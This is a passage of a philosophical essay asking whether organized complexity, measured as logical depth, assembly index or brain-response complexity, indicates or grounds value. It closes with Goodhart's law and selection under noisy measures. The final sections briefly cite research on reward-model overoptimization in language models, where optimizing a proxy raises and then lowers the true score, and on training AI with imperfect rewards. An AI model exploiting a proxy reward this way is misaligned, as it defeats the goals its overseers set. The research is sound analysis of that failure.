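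A similar problem arises with scientific theories. Vidal and Delahaye say that the most important theories are those that required the greatest effort, but add that the effort must be "well-formed and well-informed". They need this condition because false theories can also take enormous effort, as when astronomers spent more than a thousand years refining Ptolemy's model of the planets. Presumably well-informed effort tends towards the truth, which is a different value from complexity.

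In their theory, happiness matters only as a means. Pleasure and pain evolved to keep organisms alive and reproducing, stress makes reproduction less likely, and happy people are better at developing their abilities and relationships. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, gives a general reason to distrust deriving one value from another in this way. A little more freedom may make people happier, but someone who cared only about happiness would abandon freedom if they found a more effective way to produce happiness. Similarly, someone who cared only about complexity would keep people happy only while that was the best way to get more complexity.

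The theory also does not easily explain why we should relieve pain that serves no purpose. Giving morphine to a patient with a few hours to live creates almost no complexity and may dull her thinking. Yet it would be good to give it to her even if she had no family to be grateful for it.

### Describing what people value

Vidal and Delahaye allow that organized complexity could be a descriptive value instead of a normative one. It would then help explain why an agent values certain things, but it wouldn't make those things good. On this reading, the first three premises of their argument could be true and the conclusion still false. The descriptive claim is also weaker than the indicator thesis, because it concerns what people care about and not whether they are right to.

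Zenil suggests that an ethics of logical depth may explain why humans hoard things, and why we may favour museums and space exploration over giving money to the poor. Someone who thinks those priorities are wrong could accept this explanation and still think it describes a bias. Zenil also argues that the theory offers little practical guidance because nobody can compute depth. This objection is less damaging, since nobody can measure happiness exactly either, and hedonists still give advice.

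### The work that a message saves

Computer scientists called depth a measure of value before anyone built an ethics on it. *Organized Complexity* (2016), an earlier paper by the same two authors, says that depth tries to measure "the real value of the information" in a string, and contrasts it with a record of coin tosses, which it calls totally useless. "Value" here seems to mean usefulness, and the idea comes from Bennett.

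*Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a survey, quotes the passage in which Bennett proposes depth as a formal measure of value. He argues that a message's value lies in its "buried redundancy" rather than in its unpredictable parts or obvious repetitions. Buried redundancy consists of things the receiver could have worked out without being told, but only with considerable effort. The message's value is therefore the work its originator plausibly did and its receiver doesn't have to repeat. Bennett's example is a table of the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the calculation.

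This value is instrumental. A navigator wants the table because it helps steer a ship, and would have less use for it if a computer on board could produce the same figures in a second. A table for an imaginary solar system could be just as deep and save just as much calculation, but the saving would matter only to someone who had a reason to do the calculation.

An example from Vidal and Delahaye supports the same reading. Nineteenth-century mathematicians compiled large tables of prime numbers, which were worth keeping at the time. Vidal and Delahaye think storing such tables is unnecessary now that computers generate primes so quickly, even though they elsewhere list the sequence of primes among their examples of great depth. A given table now saves less labour, but its depth has not changed, because depth counts the steps of a fixed ideal computer. Better methods may, however, have lowered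 our estimates of that depth.

*Feasible Depth*, a paper on versions of depth for computers with limited resources, also equates the value of a sequence with its useful information content. It reports that Bennett proved that the set of programs that eventually halt is deep, and took its depth as evidence of its usefulness. A complete list of those programs would be useful, since it would settle many open questions in mathematics. But evidence of usefulness indicates instrumental value, and the ground thesis needs a ground of final value.

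In *Measuring Complexity*, Szabo (1994) begins by asking whether complexity is valuable or costly. He thinks depth comes closer to measuring value than a count of bits does, because describing a hot gas takes as many bits as describing a condor's DNA. Depth still seems a better measure of cost than of value. Vidal and Delahaye say that the harder an object would be to rebuild, the more value it has, but this is a reason to protect only the things we would want to rebuild. A repealed tax code built up over decades of amendments may be extremely hard to reconstruct, but only a few historians would want it back.

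Someone could hold that the work stored in an object has final value. Visitors may admire a medieval cathedral for the generations of labour that went into it, not because it saves them from building one. But then they value the cathedral's past rather than its depth, as does someone who prefers an evolved forest to an identical one that arose by a fluke.

### Nozick's organic unity

Philosophers have defended a similar view without using the theory of computation. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposes that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity, which depends on how diverse its material is and how tightly that material is unified. A blank wall has little organic unity because it has no variety to unify, and a scrapheap has little because its varied parts don't form a whole. A great painting has more because it brings many shapes and colours into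 one composition. So do a good theory, which explains many different phenomena by a few laws, and an animal, whose organs work together to keep it alive.

Nozick's view matches the theory of depth in the simplest cases. A string of zeros has no diversity and a record of coin tosses has no unity, so neither has much value on either view. The two views differ on the pull-tab, which is deep but, as a small piece of bent metal, has little diversity to unify. Nozick can therefore agree with Bennett that it is worthless.

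Treating organized complexity as valuable in itself also makes it easier to explain what people respond to when they judge things valuable. Writers on art have praised unity in variety for centuries, and Francis Hutcheson defined beauty in 1725 as "uniformity amidst variety". People don't admire a painting for the running time of the shortest program that generates it. Getting from what people value to what is valuable still takes an argument, but a shorter one, because people often give organic unity as their reason.

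The most serious objection is that some bad things are highly unified. A severe depression can give a single theme to everything a person perceives, remembers and expects. This may unify her mental life more than ordinary contentment would, but it makes her life worse. Perhaps unity amplifies the value, good or bad, of the things it unifies, so that it improves a good life and worsens a miserable one. Unity could then be an important part of many valuable wholes without being what makes them valuable.

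Simple pleasures are also a problem. A drink of cold water on a hot day is good, but not because it brings much diverse material together. Nozick can allow for some cases like this, since he presents organic unity as the basic dimension of intrinsic value without insisting that it explains every difference in value. But if he has to exempt both pleasure and pain, the exception will be large.

Conspiracy theories show that a theory can be unified without being true. A theory that traces wars, epidemics and market crashes to one secret committee unifies far more events than the truth does, but it is worthless as an explanation. Nozick could answer that a true belief is also unified with the fact it is about, and that a false belief lacks this unity. That may be right, but it extends the notion of unity considerably, and he has no formula for weighing one kind of unity against another. Logical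 depth at least has the advantage of an exact definition.

### Happiness from a wire

Ordinary reactions to artificial pleasure also give some support to the idea that complexity matters. In *Complexity based moral values*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, a user called Dmytry suggested that much of common-sense morality rests on an intuitive notion of complexity. Happiness seems worth pursuing when it comes from complex stimuli passing through complex circuits in the brain, but bad when it comes from a wire, a resistor and a battery. Dmytry found such wireheading revolting because it is simple and banal, and objected far less to hallucinogens.

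The post suggests something similar about numbers of people. Two strangers seem to count for about twice as much as one, but two exact duplicates who diverged a few minutes ago don't obviously count for twice as much. Complexity works the same way, because copies add little to it.

Another user objected that people want others to be happy "for specific reasons, that just happen to not be simple". We are glad if someone is happy because she is enjoying a work of art, but we would not be glad in the same way if she were happy because she had counted the red and black cars on her way to work and the greatest common divisor of the two numbers was prime. Dmytry answered that the car-counting condition is very simple compared with the visual processing that art requires. Someone replied that the cars only stood in for any arbitrary complex condition, because a truly complex one can't be written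 down briefly. One user asked whether Dmytry would take a pill that made happiness depend on a hash function, a procedure that scrambles its input into a seemingly arbitrary output, if the function was more complex than whatever makes people happy now.

Dmytry pointed out that most hash functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that we would respect someone who took pleasure in breaking codes. But breaking codes takes skill and understanding, which could explain the respect. Another user noted that hash functions don't have to be simple. If an extremely complicated but pointless trigger for happiness still seems no better than a wire, then we don't value the complexity of the cause.

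A thought experiment by Nozick suggests another explanation for the revulsion at wireheading. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. The experiences could be as complex as those of a real life, with elaborate friendships and great novels to write, but many people would still refuse to plug in. They seem to want real friends and real achievements. Wireheading takes these away along with the complexity, so we can't tell from the revulsion which loss we mind.

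A later comment in the *Complexity based moral values* discussion compares complexity in morality to consistency in belief. If all your beliefs are true, they will be consistent, but you can also make your beliefs consistent by changing a true one to fit a false one. Similarly, according to the comment, humans value complex things, but the complexity is "a result, not a cause", and not something to aim at for its own sake. A person who cares about her friends, her music and her work will have a complex life without trying to make it complex. The comparison isn't exact, because true beliefs have to be consistent, whereas some good things, such as simple contentment, may not be complex. Anyone who accepts the ground thesis will also deny that complexity is only a result. But the comment offers an alternative explanation that fits the same examples.

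Dmytry's own claim was mostly descriptive. When pressed for a definition, Dmytry suggested that the size of our mental representation of someone may influence our moral comparisons. This tendency could have evolved because people represent members of their own group in more detail than strangers, so caring more about whatever they represent in detail would lead them to favour their group. If the intuition arose this way, that explains why we neglect strangers but gives us no reason to think they matter less.

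### Complex values and complex outcomes

These ideas are easy to confuse with what Yudkowsky calls the complexity of value. He argues that a full description of what is worth wanting would require a great deal of information, or in technical terms, that it has high Kolmogorov complexity. In support, he cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, which includes life, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. The items don't seem to reduce to one another.

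The thesis is about how long a description of our values would be, and it doesn't imply that complex things are better than simple ones. It is a problem for Vidal and Delahaye, because their basic principle fits in a sentence. Yudkowsky expects any such reduction to fail, and cites as a warning the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce all human value to better compression of what we perceive. One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that most long strings have no short description. On its own, this is weak evidence about human values, because they are not a string picked at random. The variety of Frankena's list is better evidence.

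Wei Dai, a computer engineer, added a distinction between complex values and complex outcomes. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human being and one more, an overriding desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. The alien would behave much like a human until it gained enough power to do this, and then it would make the universe fairly simple, even though its values are as complex as ours.

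A complex outcome can also come from a simple value. The wish to win at the board game Go is easy to describe, but perfect play would be very intricate. In principle, a short program could find it by searching through every possible game, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low. The search would take longer than any real computer could run, and nobody knows of a short program that avoids it, so perfect play may well be very deep. The desire for as much organized complexity as possible is also a simple value. It could lead to a very complex world, but it doesn't require that world to contain friendship, freedom or anything else on Frankena's list.

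## Why complexity accompanies life, mind and culture in nature

Forests, minds and libraries are all deep, and most people value them. Anyone who denies that depth makes them valuable must explain why depth and value occur together so often. A good explanation starts with a limit on how quickly depth can grow.

### The slow growth law

Bennett proved that a deterministic process cannot quickly turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a process involving chance is unlikely to. He calls this the slow growth law.

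The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a quick recipe, 50 bits long, turned a shallow string into a deep one. The shallow string has a quick program with almost no surplus bits, and adding the recipe gives a quick program for the deep string. But every quick program for a deep string contains surplus bits, say 100. The recipe can account for at most 50 of them, so about 50 must be in the shallow string's program, which contradicts the premise that it has almost none. Bennett's exact version makes small allowances for bookkeeping and for differences in speed between computers.

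The Second Law of thermodynamics would allow the sugars and salts in Charles Bennett's flask of sterile nutrient to turn into bacteria unaided, but the slow growth law makes this very improbable. If someone adds a single bacterium, the change takes a day or two, because the bacterium carries the results of billions of years of evolution.

Vidal and Delahaye think that scientists could have used the law, without doing any experiments, to refute spontaneous generation, the old belief that living things can arise from lifeless matter in a few days. This seems too strong, because a quick change from one deep thing to another is consistent with the law. Experimenters made their broths from meat, hay or yeast, so the broths were full of the remains of organisms and probably deep already.

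Depth can also appear suddenly if the slow work happened earlier. If someone combines a deep string bit by bit with a string of coin tosses, the result looks as random as the tosses. The result and the tosses are each shallow on their own, but anyone who has both can quickly recover the deep string.

The law only limits how fast depth can grow, and many things never gain depth at anything near that rate. The sun is about as old as the Earth, but *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* suggests that the sun's hot, turbulent gas soon destroys the details of its past, such as where its sunspots were. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) reports that systems can have long-range correlations, which physicists often treat as a mark of complex systems, without having much depth. To become deep, a system has to keep the results of earlier steps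 and build on them.

### Selection, learning and culture

Natural selection, learning and cultural transmission are the main processes we know of that accumulate depth in nature. In natural selection, offspring inherit most of what worked for their parents, so each generation starts from the results of all the earlier ones. Learning does something similar within a single life, and cultural transmission passes on what people have learned. A violin maker in 1700 could use the discoveries of earlier makers without repeating their failures. Computers can also produce deep objects, but they are themselves products of culture.

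The same processes produced beings that can feel, and the things they care about. Pain probably evolved because animals that felt it protected their injuries. People born unable to feel pain often damage their joints and burn themselves badly. Animals that learn tend to repeat what felt good and avoid what hurt. Humans also learn from one another, and so acquire languages, friendships, music and science.

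Complexity and value therefore share causes. Towns with many bakeries tend to have many dentists because both come with a large population, but we wouldn't expect opening a bakery to attract a dentist. Similarly, a long history of selection and learning tends to produce both intricate structures and creatures whose lives can go well or badly.

In culture, caring about something can also make it complex. A composer may revise a string quartet for months because she wants it to be good, and the revisions make it deeper. People rarely spend that long on things that don't matter to them.

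All of this is compatible with the ground thesis, on which complexity itself makes things valuable. But it weakens one of the better arguments for that thesis, the inference to the best explanation. If shared causes are enough to explain why the things we value are complex, we don't need to suppose that their complexity makes them valuable.

### Molecular complexity as a sign of life

If complex structures usually come from a long history of selection, complex molecules should be evidence of life, even on a planet whose organisms are nothing like ours. *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea with the assembly index, which is easier to apply than logical depth. A molecule's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from its chemical bonds, if any piece already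 made can be reused.

The same count works for letters. ABABABAB takes three steps: join A to B, join two copies of AB, then join two copies of ABAB. A string of eight different letters takes seven, because no part can be reused. *Formalising the Pathways to Life Using Assembly Spaces* compares the index to Kolmogorov complexity, since both depend on the shortest way to produce an object. However, the index is computable for every finite object because it allows only joining steps.

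It also shares a weakness with Kolmogorov complexity, in that a random jumble scores highly. Assembly theory, the wider theory behind the index, deals with this by counting copies as well. A single complicated molecule might be an accident, but ten thousand identical ones suggest that something is making them. Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, give the formula for the total assembly of a collection of objects:

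A = Σ e^(aᵢ) · (nᵢ − 1) / N

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of the i-th kind of object, nᵢ is the number of copies, N is the total number of objects, and the sum runs over all kinds. A kind with only one copy contributes nothing. Each further copy adds the same amount, and each extra joining step multiplies the contribution by about 2.7.

Marshall and colleagues first estimated how likely molecules with a high index are to form by chance. They modelled assembly as a random walk through a branching tree of possible products and generated three million such trees. Under their assumptions, the chance of forming a particular molecule with an index between 15 and 20 falls to about one in 10²³. That is roughly one molecule in a mole (about a tablespoon, for water), too little for any known instrument to detect.

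To measure the index in real samples, they used a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into fragments. A molecule with a more varied structure gives more kinds of fragment. In more than a hundred molecules whose index they had calculated, the number of peaks in the fragment spectrum had a correlation of 0.89 with the index.

Finally, they tested many kinds of mixtures. Some came from living things, including bacteria, yeast, home-brewed beer and Scotch whisky. Others were extracts of quartz and granite, laboratory mixtures that imitate chemistry before life, or dead material such as coal and burnt yeast. The team analysed several samples without knowing what they were, including part of the Murchison meteorite and biological material about 14 million years old. Only samples from living things scored above about 15. Some of the whisky and a sample of bay sediment scored lower even though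 organisms had made or altered them, so a low score doesn't show that a sample has nothing to do with life.

### The dispute over minerals

Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, looked for high indices in minerals. Some minerals contain molecule-like clusters, whose atoms are bonded strongly to each other and weakly to their surroundings. The researchers calculated the index of these clusters with both an exact method and the "split-branch" method that Marshall and colleagues used, which is quicker but tends to give a slightly higher number. They think that a threshold of 15 by the split-branch method probably corresponds to 13 or 14 by the exact method.

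| Molecule or mineral cluster | Split-branch index | Exact index |
|---|---|---|
| Tryptophan, an amino acid | 12 | 11 |
| Fluor-uvite, a tourmaline | 14 | 11 |
| Vanarsite | 16 | 11 |
| Paddlewheelite | 17 | 13 |
| Ewingite | 20 | 18 |
| Ilmajokite | 21 | 18 |

Ewingite and ilmajokite exceed the threshold by either method. Ewingite is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because it forms when water and oxygen alter older minerals, and most of the oxygen in our air comes from photosynthesis. Ilmajokite has no such link with life.

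Hazen and colleagues consider two ways supporters of assembly theory could respond. One is to limit the test to organic molecules, which would mean giving up the claim that high complexity is a sign of life in any chemistry. The other is to raise the threshold and accept that it is fuzzy. Minerals may have an upper limit not far above 21, whereas life and technology may be able to keep producing more complex things indefinitely.

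In *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* (2024), Walker, Mathis and colleagues replied that their own indices were measured on covalently bonded organic molecules, while those of the minerals are theoretical. Hazen and colleagues published a *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required’* (2024) on the same day. The difference between measured and theoretical indices matters because nobody has shown that a mass spectrometer would give the ilmajokite cluster a score of 21. But it also narrows the original claim to a regularity in the organic molecules that researchers have measured, which is useful evidence but not a general law about complexity and life.

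The minerals also suggest that the assembly index and logical depth can differ. Such clusters can assemble spontaneously in water, perhaps because charge and shape leave the atoms few ways to fit together. If a computer could simulate that process quickly, the clusters would be shallow despite their high index. They would then be a counterexample to assembly theory's threshold but not to the slow growth law.

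Later work has kept the threshold while limiting its scope. *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) proposes a challenge to produce detectable amounts of high-index molecules from simple ingredients without life. It gives tryptophan, with an index of 14, as an example of the highest index yet seen in molecules formed without life. Hazen and colleagues list the same molecule at 11 or 12, a difference that matters when the threshold is 15. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) describes the threshold as an empirical one for the water-based organic chemistry that the researchers studied. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) likewise says that, "in a dataset" of samples, only life produced molecules with an index above 15 in more than 10,000 copies.

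In *The Physics of Causation*, also from 2026, the threshold rises with the amount of lifeless matter, because more material gives more chances for something complex to form by accident. The paper's theoretical estimate is about 20 for a mole of material, 44 for a system with as many molecules as the Earth has atoms, and 71 for one on the scale of the cosmos.

In August 2026 Rutter and colleagues, from the same Glasgow laboratory as Marshall, still put the boundary at about 15 and did not discuss the minerals. They trained a machine-learning model to estimate the index from the simpler spectra that some planned space missions will collect. The model tends to underestimate high indices, which makes false alarms less likely.

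Two of their other results bear on complexity as a sign of value. First, the choice of measure matters. Benzo(j)fluoranthene, which chemists have found in meteorites, has an assembly index of only 6, but it scores about 1,000 on the Bertz scale, an older measure of molecular complexity. That score is typical of molecules with an assembly index of 15. Second, molecules in a database that includes both natural and synthetic compounds tend to have a higher assembly index than molecules of the same size in a database of natural products alone. Rutter and colleagues suggest that some synthetic drugs could serve as signs of technology. A drug with a very high index would be good evidence that chemists exist, even though the drug itself is not alive.

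### Brain responses as a sign of consciousness

Doctors sometimes need to know whether a patient who cannot respond is conscious. One of the most successful tests uses the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Casali, Gosseries and colleagues introduced in *A theoretically based index of consciousness independent of sensory processing and behavior* (2013). The index draws on integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how a system combines information.

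A researcher holds a magnetic coil against the patient's head and sends a brief pulse into the brain, while electrodes on the scalp record the response. After averaging the responses to many pulses, the researcher estimates which patches of the cortex responded and when. The result is a grid with a row for each patch and a column for each moment. It has a 1 wherever the response clearly exceeds the background activity and a 0 everywhere else. A compression algorithm then counts the distinct patterns in the grid:

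PCI = c · log₂ L / (L · H)

Here c is the number of distinct patterns and L is the number of entries in the grid. H corrects for the share of entries that are 1s. If that share is p, then H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). A random grid would score about 1.

In deep sleep, the response often stays near the coil or spreads across the brain as one slow wave. Either way, the grid is repetitive and the score is low. In a waking brain, different regions respond at different times, so the grid is harder to compress. Random noise would be even harder to compress, but averaging over many pulses removes most of the activity unrelated to the pulse. PCI therefore measures how varied the brain's reliable response is, which differs from logical depth.

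Moore insisted that anyone who uses one thing as a sign of another must be able to recognize each without the other. Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues met this requirement in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016). They began with 150 people, some healthy and some with brain injuries, who could say whether they had been conscious. The conscious conditions included wakefulness, dreaming and anaesthesia with ketamine, after which people who had seemed unconscious reported vivid experiences. A cutoff of 0.31 on the complexity index separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error.

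The researchers then applied the cutoff to patients who could not communicate. Of 38 patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above it. So did 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state, who are awake at times but show no such signs.

These nine patients may have been conscious but unable to show it, or the test may have been wrong about them. The first possibility is realistic. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) used brain recordings to show that 60 of 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands could still follow instructions, such as imagining playing tennis. But they used a different test on different patients, so their results can't settle whether Casarotto's nine were conscious.

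The perfect result in the first group also warrants some caution because the researchers chose the cutoff to fit that group, so a new sample is a better test. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients Using the Perturbational Complexity Index* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) applied the same cutoff to independently collected patient data. Eleven of 12 minimally conscious patients scored above it, as did 4 of 11 patients in a vegetative state. The sample was small, but the results were close to the earlier ones.

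Complexity is therefore a good sign of consciousness in human brains. These studies don't show that it would be as good a sign in a machine or an insect, because the researchers tested only humans.

### Signal diversity under psychedelics

Unconscious people usually have less varied brain activity than people who are awake. In *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses of ketamine, LSD and psilocybin* (2017), Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues looked for an increase in variety. They recorded the magnetic fields of volunteers' brains without magnetic stimulation, and measured the diversity of the signals by how hard they were to compress. With all three drugs, diversity rose above its level in normal wakefulness.

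People on LSD have more diverse brain signals than the rest of us, but there are reasons to doubt that they are more conscious. Signal diversity is close to Kolmogorov complexity, so random activity raises it, and a noisy brain could score higher than a healthy one. Researchers also established the link between diversity and consciousness by comparing ordinary wakefulness with sleep and anaesthesia, and it may not hold beyond that range.

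Tests with magnetic pulses support these doubts. In 2020 Farnes and colleagues gave volunteers low doses of ketamine and found that the diversity of spontaneous activity increased but PCI did not. Ort and colleagues found the same with psilocybin in 2023. The two measures therefore give different results for psychedelics, although their results for sleep and anaesthesia are similar.

There may also be no single scale on which the psychedelic state is higher. Tim Bayne and Olivia Carter argue in *Dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state* (2018) that psychedelic drugs enhance some aspects of consciousness and impair others. Someone might see colours more intensely but find it harder to concentrate or follow a conversation.

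Even if the drugs did increase consciousness, the resulting state would not necessarily be better. Some people have blissful experiences on LSD and others are terrified for hours, and a high diversity score doesn't distinguish the two.

### Where the sign is weak in nature

Genome size is a poor guide to almost anything people value. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the units of the genetic code, while the onion's has about 16 billion. The largest known genome, at about 160 billion, belongs to *Tmesipteris oblanceolata*, a small fern from New Caledonia. Much of the DNA in very large genomes consists of repeated sequences, which add little depth. Genome size is therefore a bad measure of organized complexity, and these comparisons can't tell us how good a sign of value organized complexity is.

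Most life on Earth is a harder case. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimate in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that plants contain about 450 of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things, and animals about 2 billion. Plants and bacteria have evolved for as long as we have and are certainly deep, but as far as anyone knows, they feel nothing. If only experience has final value, most of the deep matter on Earth has none, and depth is at best a sign that minds might be nearby. Depth is a much better guide to value if all life has final value.

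Parasites show that selection can produce complexity that makes the world worse. The malaria parasite takes different forms in the mosquito, the human liver and the blood, and keeps changing the proteins it displays to the immune system. The World Health Organization estimated that malaria killed 597,000 people in 2023, most of them young children in Africa. Selection favours whatever helps an organism reproduce, so parasites can also become simpler. A tapeworm has no gut because it absorbs food that its host has digested.

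Human societies can become more complex without making their members healthier. Between about 950 and 1300, the people of Dickson Mounds in Illinois took up intensive maize farming and joined the trade networks of the Mississippian culture, which had large towns and powerful chiefs. In *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* (1987), Jared Diamond reports what the anthropologist George Armelagos and his colleagues found when they studied skeletons from the site. Tooth defects that indicate malnutrition became nearly 50% more common, bone damage from infectious disease tripled, and life expectancy at birth fell from about 26 years to 19.

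These figures may exaggerate the decline. *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), by James Wood and colleagues, points out that a growing population has more babies, and so more infant burials, even if each baby is as likely to survive as before. Disease also marks bone only if the patient lives long enough, so more damaged skeletons can mean that more people lived longer with disease. Even so, little in the record suggests that greater complexity made the people of Dickson Mounds healthier. Much later, complex societies produced vaccines and clean water, and people began to live far longer.

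### How much a positive result proves

The value of a sign depends partly on how many things show it without having what it indicates. Suppose 1 in 1,000 objects has a mind, and 95% of the objects with minds pass a complexity test. Passing is strong evidence of a mind if only 0.1% of the other objects pass, but much weaker evidence if 10% of them do.

| | 0.1% of mindless objects pass | 10% of mindless objects pass |
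|---|---|---|
| Objects with minds that pass | 950 | 950 |
| Mindless objects that pass | 999 | 99,900 |
| Chance that an object that passes has a mind | About 49% | Under 1% |

The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. In the first case, the chance that an object that passes the test has a mind is 950 / (950 + 999), or about 49%. In the second it is 950 / (950 + 99,900), or about 0.9%. The two cases differ only in the objects without minds. Even in the first case, an object that passes is slightly more likely not to have a mind, because minds are so rare to begin with.

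A small study can't easily distinguish the two cases. If 10% of mindless objects could pass the test, there would still be about a 4% chance that none in a sample of thirty would pass. So a test could have a perfect record on a few dozen samples and still be nearly useless if minds are rare.

The search for life on other worlds faces the same problem. Hazen and colleagues suggest that Titan, a moon of Saturn rich in organic compounds, may have produced complex organic crystals without life. Chemists have made such crystals in the laboratory under similar conditions, with estimated indices of only 5 to 10, but billions of years on Titan may have produced more complex ones. If so, a high index there would be weaker evidence of life than the same index on a moon where lifeless chemistry is simple.

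## What is lost when things are selected for complexity

Suppose an archive has room for one object out of a million, and its curators want to keep the most valuable. They can't measure value directly, so they rank the objects by organized complexity and keep the top one. If complexity is a good sign of value, they will do far better than by picking at random, but they will probably still miss the most valuable object. How much value they lose depends on how value and complexity vary together.

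### Why the top score overstates value

Manheim and Garrabrant call this shortfall regressional Goodhart, the simplest of their four forms of Goodhart's law. Let G be an object's value and M its measured complexity, and suppose that

M = G + X

where X is the error, the part of the score that value doesn't account for. The error is positive for Bennett's pull-tab, which is deep but worthless, and negative for simple contentment, which is better than its complexity suggests. (The equation treats value as something other than complexity, which a defender of the ground thesis may reject.)

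An object can score highly on M because it is valuable or because its measurement error is large, and most top scores reflect both. Curators who pick the objects with the highest M therefore select for error as well as value. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

The size of the effect is easy to derive if G and X are independent, follow normal distributions (bell curves) and have means of 0. Take the quantity G − kM, where k is a constant. Its covariance with M is Var(G) − k(Var(G) + Var(X)), which is zero if k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)). Here zero covariance implies independence, because both quantities are sums of the same two normal variables. Learning M then tells us nothing about G − kM, whose average remains 0, so the average of G must be k times M:

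E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a version that allows for nonzero means. In their interpretation, selection effort is divided between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances. If both means are 0 and both variances are 1, the expected value is half the score, so an object with a complexity score of 4 has an expected value of 2 and an expected error of 2.

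### The best of a million

With variances of 1, M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives 4.86 as the mean of the largest of a million draws from a standard normal distribution. The top complexity score is therefore about 4.86 × 1.41, or 6.9, and the object with that score has an expected value of about 3.4. The most valuable object in the million has a value of about 4.9, so by choosing for complexity the curators lose about 1.4 units, or 29% of what a perfect judge of value would have obtained.

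That percentage depends only on the correlation between M and G, which is about 0.71 here, so the curators can expect 71% of the best available value however many objects there are.

They have still chosen well, because the average object has a value of 0 and only about 300 of the million are above 3.4. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* makes a similar point about basketball, where height is a great advantage but the tallest player is not the best. Unless the correlation is perfect, the chance that one candidate comes first on both measures shrinks towards zero as the number of candidates grows.

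Searching more widely helps, but less than a better measure would. With a billion objects to choose from, the most complex has an expected value of 4.3, still below the 4.9 that a perfect judge could expect from the original million. To match that judge, the curators would have to search nearly 200 billion objects.

In this model expected value always rises with the score, so more selection is always better than less, even though part of the effort is wasted. An argument from Goodhart's law that maximizing complexity would end badly therefore needs a further premise. Gao and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion about their experiments with language models, in which one model's scores served as the true goal. As they optimized a proxy for those scores harder, the true score rose and then fell. They inferred that either the noise had a different distribution or some other form of Goodhart's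 law applied.

The curators can avoid disappointment by halving every score, but this doesn't change the ranking. A correction changes their choice only if complexity is a better sign of value for some kinds of object than for others. Suppose G has a variance of 1 among both organisms and minerals, while the error has a variance of 1 among organisms and 4 among minerals. A mineral with a score of 6 has an expected value of 1.2, and an organism with a score of 4 has an expected value of 2. Someone who uses complexity as a sign of value should therefore save the organism, even though someone who maximizes complexity will save the mineral.

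### Errors with heavy tails

The normal distribution makes extreme errors very rare. Fewer than one in a hundred draws that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also more than 5 above it. Very high scores therefore tend to combine a fairly large G with a fairly large X, since an enormous value of either one is much less likely.

Some quantities, such as personal wealth, have much heavier tails. In a power law, the chance of exceeding x falls as a fixed power of x. If that chance is 1/x³, doubling x divides it by only eight, however large x already is. When the error follows a power law and value doesn't, a very high score nearly always results from a huge error.

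For example, let G be normal with a variance of 1, as before, and let the error X be at least 1, with a probability of 1/x³ of exceeding any x above 1. X then has a variance of 0.75, so the correlation between M and G is about 0.76, slightly higher than with normal errors. The table compares the two cases as the curators become more selective.

| Share of objects kept | Average value, normal error | Average value, power-law error |
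|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Top 3% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

With power-law errors, moderate selection works at least as well as before, but extreme selection is almost as bad as choosing at random. The correlation across the whole population does not reveal this.

Two papers prove more general results. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is about training AI systems with imperfect rewards, but two of its theorems apply to any sum of value and error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) is about whether M and G remain correlated among the top scorers. All the results in the next table assume that G and X are independent. The exponents are those of the probability density, so a 1/x³ chance of exceeding x corresponds to an exponent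 of 4.

| Paper | Value G | Error X | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Finite mean; tail thinner than the error's by more than a factor of t at height t | Subexponential | Average G returns to the population average |
| Kwa and colleagues | Finite mean, no upper limit | Tail thinner than any exponential | Average G grows without limit |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Normal | Normal | Correlation falls to zero, very slowly |
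| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law, exponent above 3 and not equal to 4 | Correlation becomes negative |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Power law, exponent above 3 | Power law, exponent above 3 | Correlation approaches 1 if the error has the thinner tail, and becomes negative if it has the thicker one |

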